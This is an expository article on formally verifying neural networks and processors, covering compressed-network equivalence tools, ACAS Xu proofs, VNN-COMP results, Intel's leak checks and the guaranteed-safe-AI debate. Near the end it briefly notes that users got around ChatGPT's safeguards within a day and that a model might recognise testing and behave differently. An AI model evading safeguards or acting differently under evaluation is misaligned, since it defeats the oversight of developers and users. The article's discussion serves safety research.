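The first term comes from the change in this layer's weight, and the second from changes in earlier layers. If w = 3, v = 3.1, a is between 0 and 2, and d is between 0 and 0.1, then the difference is between −0.2 and 0.31. Bounding the networks separately would give a range of −5.89 to 6.

The true range is 0 to 0.11. The calculated range is wider because the calculation treats a and d as independent, although both depend on x. It is an over-approximation, like Intel's simulations with unknown values, so it can cause a false alarm but not a false proof. A tool can tighten the range by keeping a and d as expressions in x for longer, or by splitting the input region in half and analysing each half separately.

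*NEURODIFF* (Paulsen et al., 2020) made this approach much more precise. Its example is a small network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, compared with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately gives a range of −21.83 to 21.12 for the difference between their outputs. ReluDiff, an earlier differential tool, replaces its expressions with fixed numbers whenever a neuron might be either on or off, and finds a range of −3.11 to 2.56. NeuroDiff keeps more of the expressions and narrows the range to −1.65 to 1.18.

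The NeuroDiff paper reports tests on 49 networks, 45 of them for aircraft collision avoidance, each compressed by cutting its weights from 32 bits to 16. For the collision-avoidance networks, whose outputs range from −0.5 to 0.5, the original and compressed outputs had to agree to within ε = 0.01. The results table lists 138 of 143 tasks as proved, compared with 91 for an improved version of ReluDiff. On a digit-recognition network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, NeuroDiff could verify the compressed version for changes of up to 6 grey levels out of 255 in every pixel at once. This was good progress in 2020, but going from 32 bits to 16 typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%, and developers now often go down to 8 or 4 bits.

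### Which properties benefit

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, writes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the example above, x is one of these unknowns, so the two totals are 2x and 1.9x, and their difference is 0.1x. The set of values these expressions can take is called a zonotope. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. A worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that if the two networks are identical, the third zonotope stays at exactly zero. Bounding each network separately would still allow a nonzero difference.

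Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without the third zonotope to see how much it helps. The table gives the number of cases in which VeryDiff proved equivalence.

| Property | Networks | With difference tracking | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | Collision avoidance, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| ε-equivalence | Digit recognition, pruned | 352 | 23 |
| ε-equivalence | Digit recognition, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
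| Top-1 equivalence | Digit recognition, pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Digit recognition, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |

Tracking the difference between the two networks helps a lot with ε-equivalence on the larger networks, but it makes top-1 results slightly worse. Suppose VeryDiff has shown that compression changes one class's lead over another by at most 0.2. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where the original's lead is only 0.001, and there a change of 0.2 could reverse the answer. The bound doesn't settle such cases, and the tool could have used the time spent computing it to split the input region more finely. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification however a tool represents its bounds.

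The same bound is useful if the developers care only about inputs where the original's lead is at least 0.6, because the compressed network's lead on those inputs must be at least 0.4. Teuber and colleagues turn this idea into a property called δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the compressed network to choose the same class as the original whenever the original's confidence in that class is at least δ.

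Here, confidence means the probability that the network calculates from its raw scores z with the softmax function, which divides e^z for one class by the sum of e^z over all classes. If class i has a confidence of at least δ, then for every other class j

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. If compression changes every such lead by less than 2.2, the answer stays the same whenever the original is at least 90% confident. With two classes, the inequality is equivalent to the confidence condition. With five, it also includes some inputs on which the original is only about 69% confident, so VeryDiff has to prove slightly more than it needs to, which can cause false alarms.

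The new property allows checks over large parts of the input space instead of small neighbourhoods around particular images. Teuber and colleagues tried it on small networks, with 40 to 160 hidden neurons, that sort particle jets into five classes. Jets are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained the networks briefly. VeryDiff found a real counterexample in 1,427 of 1,600 cases. Many of these probably reflect serious damage to the networks, since the accuracy of some had fallen from about 75% to below 50%.

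VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 of the remaining cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN also came first in the competition. They add that the competition's standard format for properties has only now begun to allow several networks in one property, so comparing networks is still rather specialised.

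Rounding remains a gap in these proofs. Teuber and colleagues say that no available equivalence tool comes with a principled argument that its results hold for limited-precision arithmetic, so they left out the 16-bit networks on which Paulsen and Wang had tested NeuroDiff.

### When neurons no longer correspond

Differential verification compares neurons in the same position, much as equivalence checking for circuits relies on matching wires. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs the first plus twice the second. A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, with its output weights swapped to match, so both networks compute the same function. But their first neurons differ by x, which ranges from −1 to 1. With simple ranges, the formula above bounds the difference in output between −4 and 4, while bounding the networks separately gives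 a tighter range of −3 to 3.

A circuit checker would find the right pairs by simulation, and a tool could try the same with neurons. But training can spread one neuron's role over several others, leaving no single counterpart to find. Brief retraining starts from the old weights, so most neurons probably keep their roles, which would explain why difference tracking still helped with the retrained digit networks. We can't assume that neurons correspond this way in two networks trained from different random starting points.

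Teuber and colleagues tested difference tracking on small networks that classify rice grains. When the weights of the two networks differed by less than 20 in total, it typically made proofs more than 100 times faster. The speedup shrank as this difference grew, and it was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, approached the same problem by reusing proofs. A proof that a network has some property often consists of many small facts, for example that no input can break the property while neuron 3 is off and neuron 7 is on. They checked how many of these facts still held after compression. For quantised collision-avoidance networks, at least 95% of the facts still held in 94% of the proofs. For digit networks compressed by pruning 20% of their connections, at least 80% of the facts still held in only 47% of the proofs, and 20% or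 fewer held in 17% of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the two groups of networks do different jobs, but Li and Li also suspect that pruning makes corresponding neurons less similar.

Pruning alone leaves a record of which neurons were removed. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) puts a dummy neuron that always outputs 0 in each empty place, so that the two networks' layers line up again. It also requires only a stated share of the inputs in a region, rather than all of them, to satisfy the ε condition. On an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, allowing exceptions for 0.01% of inputs increased the radius of the regions that could be certified by 9% to 20%. However, the share refers to random changes to 30 pixels of an image, and an attacker would look for the exceptions.

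### How far proofs reach for language models

That classifier has about 10,000 neurons, and Li and colleagues leave transformers for future work. Nobody appears to have proved ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence between a large language model and its quantised or fine-tuned version over a broad range of prompts. Fine-tuning is meant to change some answers, so developers would first have to specify which ones should stay the same.

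A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A practical proof therefore needs a set of prompts with enough structure for a tool to analyze many of them together.

Researchers have instead proved results about quantisation methods. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) bounds the error of OPTQ, a method that compresses a model layer by layer. It also explains why a small average error is not enough. If a layer has 10,000 outputs and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, one output could be wrong by 1 and the rest exactly right, which might change the top-ranked token. The paper proves stronger bounds on the largest single error for a variant that rounds at random. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error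 Help?* (2026) contains theorems checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, but they too concern the method's average error, not the answers of a particular model.

Other guarantees apply to a running model but cover only part of its behaviour. *WitCert* (2026) bounds the error from compressing the intermediate results a model stores for earlier tokens. Its bounds apply separately to each part of each layer, and its probabilistic guarantee does not cover text generation in which each new token depends on the previous ones. *BlockCert* (2025) records how closely replacement parts reproduce a small language model on chosen prompts, and explicitly offers no guarantee for future prompts.

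For models of a useful size, the best available evidence is statistical. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on whether to accept or reject 2,500 findings and answers extracted from patients' records. Lazem and Teahan used half of the decisions to choose a threshold for the quantised model's margin between accepting and rejecting. The quantised model decides when its margin is above the threshold, and the original decides the other cases. This resembles δ-top-1 equivalence, but it uses the compressed model's confidence and a sample of cases instead of a proof.

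With a permitted disagreement rate of 5%, models quantised by rounding to 8 bits could decide at least 99.8% of cases. With simple rounding to 4 bits, the share ranged from 0% for one medical model to 94% for another. A 4-bit format called NF4 raised the range to between 82% and 100%. The 8-bit test only simulated the rounding and saved no memory. An 8-bit implementation that did save memory produced useless output on two of the 70-billion-parameter models.

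The method limits disagreement with the original, which may itself be wrong. Disagreement can also be low overall but high for one kind of decision. For one 4-bit model, 17.4% of the rejections differed from the original's decisions, even though the overall rate was within the 5% limit. Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting. Three of the models then had to refer every rejection to the original.

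## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proving stated properties of learned weights

Engineers can check a network by comparing it with another only if they already trust the other one. Otherwise, they have to state a property and prove directly that the weights satisfy it. The usual test case is the set of collision-avoidance networks used in the compression experiments, a prototype for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near.

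### A table replaced by 45 networks

ACAS Xu chooses between five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its course. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against unnecessary manoeuvres, and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That may be too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 resulting networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

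The table has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks to use. That network receives the other five: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters. It scores each possible piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

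Few trained networks are as easy to specify as these, because every input is a physical quantity and engineers had already decided what the system should do. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software also wrote the properties. Property 3, for example, requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The formal version gives a range for each of the five inputs and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score within those ranges.

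Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If that many random encounters produced no failure, the failure rate for similar encounters would be below about 2 in a million. But a network also gives advice in every situation between the tested ones, and Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out errors there too.

### Splitting into cases

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the proofs work. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, the network computes

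y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x),

and an engineer wants to prove that y is never below −0.5.

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's activation is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1, so y is between −1 and 2. This neither proves nor disproves the property, because the lower bound is below −0.5 but y can't actually be −1. That would require the first neuron to output 0, which happens only at x = −1, and the second to output 1, which happens only at x = 1.

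The tool can get tighter bounds by treating a neuron's on and off cases separately. The second neuron switches at x = 0. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. In both cases y is at least 0, which proves the property for every x.

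Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but the tool needed only two cases because the first neuron's input, x + 1, is never negative in this range. That neuron always passes its input on, and researchers call such a neuron stable. In a deeper network, splitting on one neuron tightens the bounds on later layers, which makes more neurons stable. The tool can also stop splitting a case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

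Newer tools can often avoid splitting by using straight lines as bounds. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. So y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative, and this proves the property in one step.

To find an upper limit for y, the tool needs a line below max(0, x), and it can use αx for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives y ≤ x + 1, which can be as high as 2. Setting α = 1 gives y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1, which is the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically, using a method much like the one that trains networks. The α in its name refers to this step, and the β refers to how it includes the splits in the bounds.

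The engineer uses their knowledge to state the property, and the tool checks it using only the weights and the computation graph. Neither step requires knowing what any individual neuron does.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, its input and its activation, and at first allows values that violate the neuron's activation function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, splitting a neuron into its two cases, active and inactive, only after five repairs to that neuron. Any values it finds that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample to the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

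Splitting on all 300 neurons could produce about 10^90 cases. But Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds fixed all the others. They also tried general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about these networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The best solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

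The real properties took longer. The table gives half of the ten that they tried.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
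| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Unfinished for the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for the one network tested | 11 hours |

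The counterexample in the last row was a real error, because the network disagreed with the original table on that input. Signs of this problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The developers had also gotten one of the properties wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The developers decided that this behavior was acceptable because the networks strongly prefer to repeat their previous advice.

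Each of these properties concerns the advice at a single moment, so none of them rules out a collision. To prove that following the advice keeps aircraft apart, someone would also have to model how the aircraft move and how the advice changes over time. Katz and colleagues left this for later work.

### From days to seconds

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven ranked tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

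The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 cases. Its first four properties apply to all 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. Three tools solved every case within the 116-second limit. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, typically took about eight seconds per case, including about six seconds of start-up time. It proved the first property in the table for all 45 networks, including the four for which Reluplex had failed to prove it. The hardware was also much better than in 2017, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

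Reluplex could not settle whether the strong-turn property holds, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds. So an unfinished check is no evidence that a property holds.

In plain English, Property 3 is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved it for the 42 networks on which they tested it. In the competition, the tools found counterexamples for three of the 45 networks, presumably the three that Katz and colleagues had left out. So the claim is false for the system as a whole, although the 42 proofs are correct.

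### Larger networks

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the regular track, or 95%. This figure depends a lot on which cases the organisers included, and 1,080 of them concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters. The table shows how much the results varied.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
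| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

The largest network was therefore easier to verify than the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. One reason is that some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, and there were only 18 cases. α,β-CROWN's own team, which proposed the transformer benchmark and several others, removed most of the transformer cases that were easy to prove or disprove. The team had also simplified the transformers to make verification feasible, leaving them with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%.

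The image benchmarks also test a different kind of property, called local robustness. Nobody can give a range for each pixel that describes all pictures of a pedestrian, so researchers take a picture that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of it. This needs no knowledge of the network's design and little knowledge of the subject, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise definition, so small regions around known examples have to stand in for them.

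The July 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. In their overview, Ladner and colleagues give the largest network size as 138 million parameters, the same as the year before. α,β-CROWN came first and a new tool called vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A deliberately simple program that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds, without case splitting, came ninth.

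Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than 30 million times as many as the small vision transformers. Even if a tool could handle a network that large, someone would have to specify a property to prove, and nobody has written one down for most of what people want from a language model.

### Does worst-case hardness rule out verification?

Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a method that is fast for all such networks would also solve every SAT problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

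The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Suppose p, q and r are each 0 or 1, for false or true. The formula "p or q or r" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r).

If at least one of the three is 1, the neuron outputs 0 and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the neuron outputs 1 and the result is 0. "Not p" becomes 1 − p. A formula joins many such clauses with "and", so the network adds up their results, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network can then reach that sum exactly when the formula can be true.

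The theorem rules out a method that is fast on every network, but we can't infer from it how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train. Chip verification has the same worst-case difficulty, since finding an input that makes a circuit output 1 is a SAT problem, yet engineers check circuits with millions of gates before every tape-out.

Circuits can be verified in practice because engineers ask questions that have fairly short proofs. Matching wires help in equivalence checking, and knowledge of the design helped with the Core i7. Without such help, a solver can run for hours without an answer, as it did with the 16-bit multipliers.

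For networks, bounds help most. If the input region is small, they show that most neurons are stable, which leaves few cases to check. Katz and colleagues took 6 seconds to prove that a collision-avoidance network gives the same advice everywhere within a distance of 0.01 from a certain point. Proving the same for a distance of 0.1 took four hours. Having only five inputs also helps, because a tool can divide the input region instead of splitting on neurons.

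Two of the competition's benchmarks test the hardness argument quite directly. One of them, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Three tools solved all 100 cases in 2025. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the formulas are small and random, but it shows that networks from a family that is hard in the worst case can be easy to verify in practice.

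The second, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones, without changing what the networks compute. In the example above, the stable neuron max(0, x + 1) always equals x + 1 in the given range. A program could replace it with 1 + max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which has the same value but contains two neurons that can each be on or off. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the Relusplitter cases, and the next best tool solved 35%. Some of these cases started out as ACAS Xu problems.

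The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on both the function and how the weights represent it. Chip engineers know this from multipliers, and they can choose a representation that makes the proof easier, but ordinary training does not select for one.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. In the earlier example of adding 1,000, 4 and 4, a proof that the total is at least 1,005 would be correct, but rounding can reduce the computed total to 1,000. A proof applies to the running program only if it leaves a margin larger than the rounding error or models the rounding. Intel's proofs modeled the rounding, since the specification of a floating-point instruction includes how the result is rounded.

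Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier itself. Katz and colleagues found exact arithmetic too slow for Reluplex, so they used ordinary rounded arithmetic, checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and recomputed the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee correct results.

The problem affected the scores in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly on the organisers' machine and once allowing a tolerance of one in a million. The table shows how many answers in the regular track they counted as wrong or as missing a counterexample.

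| Tool | Exact rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox bases its answers on samples, and its developer describes as unsound any answer that a property holds. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain NNV's 19 errors. All 19 were on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where the exact rule had put NNV first.

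The errors of NeuralSAT and CORA are more worrying. Most come from a benchmark whose designers hid a counterexample in every case, so any claimed proof is probably due to a bug. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs there and CORA claimed 18. Both tools still received points for these claims under the exact rule.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is hard to check unless the tool records its steps. If no other tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs, which some SAT solvers already produce, as a long-term goal for the competition. That goal seems more pressing now that an AI-written tool has come second.

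For 2026, the organisers fixed which software they use to replay counterexamples. If a counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it receives its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that the verdict on cases very close to the boundary can still depend on details of the computation.

The program that runs may also differ from the file that a tool verifies. Verifiers usually read networks in a format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that its documentation defines convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence, which says that the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". An engineer who wanted to prove that a program implements convolution correctly would first have to define the operation more precisely.

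### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the network to suit the proof. The function in the example above, max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), has the same values between −1 and 1 as

y = 1 − max(0, −x).

Here the neuron's activation is between 0 and 1, so the simplest bounds show that y is between 0 and 1. This is the exact range, found without splitting.

Training can produce weights of this second kind, with the structure a proof relies on, if someone designs it to do so. In training with bounds, the program also computes bounds on the output over a small region around each example, and penalises the network if the worst value within those bounds would be a wrong answer. The network then learns weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight, though it usually becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

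But networks that are easier to verify still often fail the check. One of the competition's benchmarks contains nine image classifiers with the same architecture. Researchers trained three in the ordinary way and six with methods that use bounds or similar sets of possible values. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 22 of the benchmark's 180 properties and found counterexamples to 131. If the properties were spread evenly over the networks, at least 71 of those counterexamples were in the six specially trained ones.

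Another common method, adversarial training, searches near each training example for inputs that the network gets wrong and trains on those. The search is not guaranteed to find the worst ones. Cordeiro and colleagues report that what developers train for can differ from what verifiers check, even for simple robustness properties.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how large the remaining difference can be. It contains two small networks, one that recognises when a person is asking a chatbot whether it is human and one that deals with medical questions a chatbot might answer harmfully. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30. They reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions. The property to be proved is that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the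 box.

Although the researchers had used adversarial training on these same boxes, α,β-CROWN proved the property for only 433 of the 1,080 and found counterexamples in the other 647. Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, since most points in a box are just lists of numbers. A more serious problem for safety is that a person may reword the question in a way the researchers didn't think of, and the proof does not cover the new wording if it falls outside the box.

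## Spectre: processors that met their specification and leaked data

In January 2018, researchers publicly disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two processor security flaws that let one program work out another's data. *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019) reports on a talk by Intel's Eli Singerman about the aftermath. Spectre affected every modern processor and had gone unnoticed for about 20 years. The processors met their specifications, so there was no implementation error for a proof to find.

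### Traces of discarded work

A processor often reaches a branch in a program before it has the data that determines which path to take. Fetching that data from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, so the processor guesses a path and starts running it, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path, leaving the program's registers and memory as if the wrong path had never run.

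But the processor doesn't undo everything. Data it fetched on the wrong path can stay in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, which makes later requests for that data faster. If a secret influenced which data the processor fetched, the timing of these requests depends on the secret. Another program can measure the timing and gradually infer the secret without permission to read it.

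Intel's proofs about the execution cluster could not have flagged this, because they show only that each result equals a specified function of the source data, without reference to time or the cache. An instruction manual likewise defines the results a program will get but mostly leaves out how long they take, which lets a company sell a faster processor that still runs old programs. The specifications for these chips cover what a processor should do but not what it shouldn't, and McLellan writes that even the most powerful formal tool in the world would have passed the chips.

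To rule out such leaks, an engineer has to compare pairs of runs. For any public data p and any two secrets s and s′, the property is

observations(p, s) = observations(p, s′)

where "observations" means everything another program can measure. No single run can violate this. A fetch that takes 50 ticks is not wrong in itself, and is a leak only if it would have taken 200 ticks with a different secret. The formula also depends on someone listing what another program can measure. If the list omits time, the proof can succeed on a chip with Spectre.

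The gap was easier to see with Meltdown. Bar Kama and Kaivola explain that the specification of a load, an instruction that reads memory, probably has two parts. The result must be the value in memory if the load causes no fault, and doesn't matter if it does. Some processors raised a fault when a program tried to load forbidden data, but still passed the data to instructions they were running speculatively. This satisfied the specification. One of the Core i7 bugs also arose because a specification treated a signal that mattered as "don't care".

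### Searching for leaks with the existing proofs

Bar Kama and Kaivola, both at Intel, went looking for other gaps of this kind in the execution cluster. They first had to decide what counts as a secret. The cluster receives instructions from privileged and ordinary programs mixed together and has no record of which data is sensitive. They therefore treated everything except an instruction's own source data as secret. For every microinstruction u, they required that there be some function f such that, whenever u runs,

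wb = f(src).

Here wb includes the main result, flags, faults and any other outputs. The equation looks like the one Intel had been proving for years, except that f can be any function. The engineers only have to know which data the result may depend on, not what the right result is.

If a microinstruction's specification defines its whole result, the old proof already establishes the new property. Data can leak when the specification leaves part of the result undefined. Suppose one instruction works on 16-bit numbers and the next on 8-bit numbers. If clock gating stops the upper half of the circuit during the second instruction, the registers there still hold half of the first instruction's data. If the specification doesn't define the upper half of the second result, the circuit may write out this old data.

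Symbolic simulation is well suited to finding such cases because its symbols show where a value came from. An output might be "a7 or b7", where each name identifies the wire and the clock tick at which the value entered, whereas an ordinary simulation would show only a 0 or a 1. Bar Kama and Kaivola added an automatic check that lists the names in each result and flags any that don't belong to the source data. It also flags every X, since an unknown value could have come from anywhere.

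In the example, the lower half of the second result contains only source symbols, but the upper half contains Xs. The Xs could be false alarms, as in the ordinary proofs, so an engineer traces each one back to a register, replaces it with a named symbol and runs the simulation again. If that symbol appears in the result, the engineer builds an ordinary simulation in which one instruction leaves data behind and the next one exposes it.

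The check applied to about 2,000 of the cluster's 5,000 microinstructions. Of these, 89.4% had fully specified results. Another 8.4% had undefined results but passed the check, and 2.2%, or roughly 44, failed. Bar Kama and Kaivola found the first real potential leak in less than a month. After about two months of work, they had found several previously unknown leak mechanisms. Ordinary simulation reproduced them, but no ordinary test would have reported them, because such tests don't check undefined results.

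Intel dealt with the leaks before the product was finished. The safest fix is to define the missing result, for example as zero, so that the usual proof covers it. Engineers can also clear the old data with an extra clock cycle, or ensure the chip's internal programs never use the instruction in a way that exposes it. Bar Kama and Kaivola like this last option least, because those programs can change.

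The work took two months, compared with twenty person-years for the Core i7 project, so the proof machinery was clearly reusable once someone had stated a new property. However, this property would not have caught Spectre, because it concerns the values that leave one cluster, and Spectre depends on speculative execution, caches and timing elsewhere in the processor. The check also left out the bypass network. It can find leaks only if the model includes the chip's power-saving features, because old data never stays in place long enough to leak when every clock is running. Intel's engineers switch those features off early in a project for simplicity.

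Bar Kama and Kaivola preferred to stop secrets from spreading further than necessary rather than list possible attacks, because they thought it too difficult to foresee every way of exploiting a secret. This rule forbids some harmless behaviour, but it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### What people can state exactly about a network

Engineers can write similar rules for some neural networks. For example, a bank may require that a lending decision not depend on the applicant's religion r:

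f(x, r) = f(x, r′) for all x, r and r′.

The bank can check this without defining a good decision. But as with Spectre, the information may get through by another route, perhaps the applicant's postcode. Other exact properties limit an output, such as a steering angle that must stay between −30 and 30 degrees, or require local robustness, as the properties for image classifiers do. The collision-avoidance properties were of this general kind.

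Honesty and harmlessness are much harder to write down. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who are among the strongest advocates of formal specifications, describe the difficulty in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose developers want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. The developers could instead forbid advice the model believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against lying has much the same problems.

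Developers could train a second network h to score how harmful an answer is, and try to prove that h(f(p)) < 0.1 for every prompt p. This property is exact, but a proof would show only that h gives the answers low scores, and a harmful answer that h misjudges would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the measure.

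### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose putting a check between the AI system and the world. It has three parts: a world model, which predicts the effects of an action; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that an action meets the specification according to the world model. For a power grid, the world model might predict how voltages respond to switching, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per hour. The AI would propose a plan, and the grid would carry it out only if the verifier accepted it.

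Nobody would have to prove anything about the AI's weights, which is a big advantage because today's verifiers can handle only small networks. The specification can also be simpler for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can't define correct pedestrian recognition in terms of pixels, but they can require that the car not hit a pedestrian.

The main argument for this effort is that testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare current AI with the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. Better theory, and presumably better materials, helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

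A natural objection is that every world model contains errors. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can include them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%. To get 99%, the model must be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps. The formula is therefore encouraging for short plans in well-understood systems, but much less so for long plans. Using it also requires a trustworthy value of ε, which would be hard to find for a model of human society.

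Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down so that regulators and the public can dispute them. They also list modest early uses, such as a computer that provably refuses a login without the right credentials.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Engineers formally checked software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. This guarded against certain bugs, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

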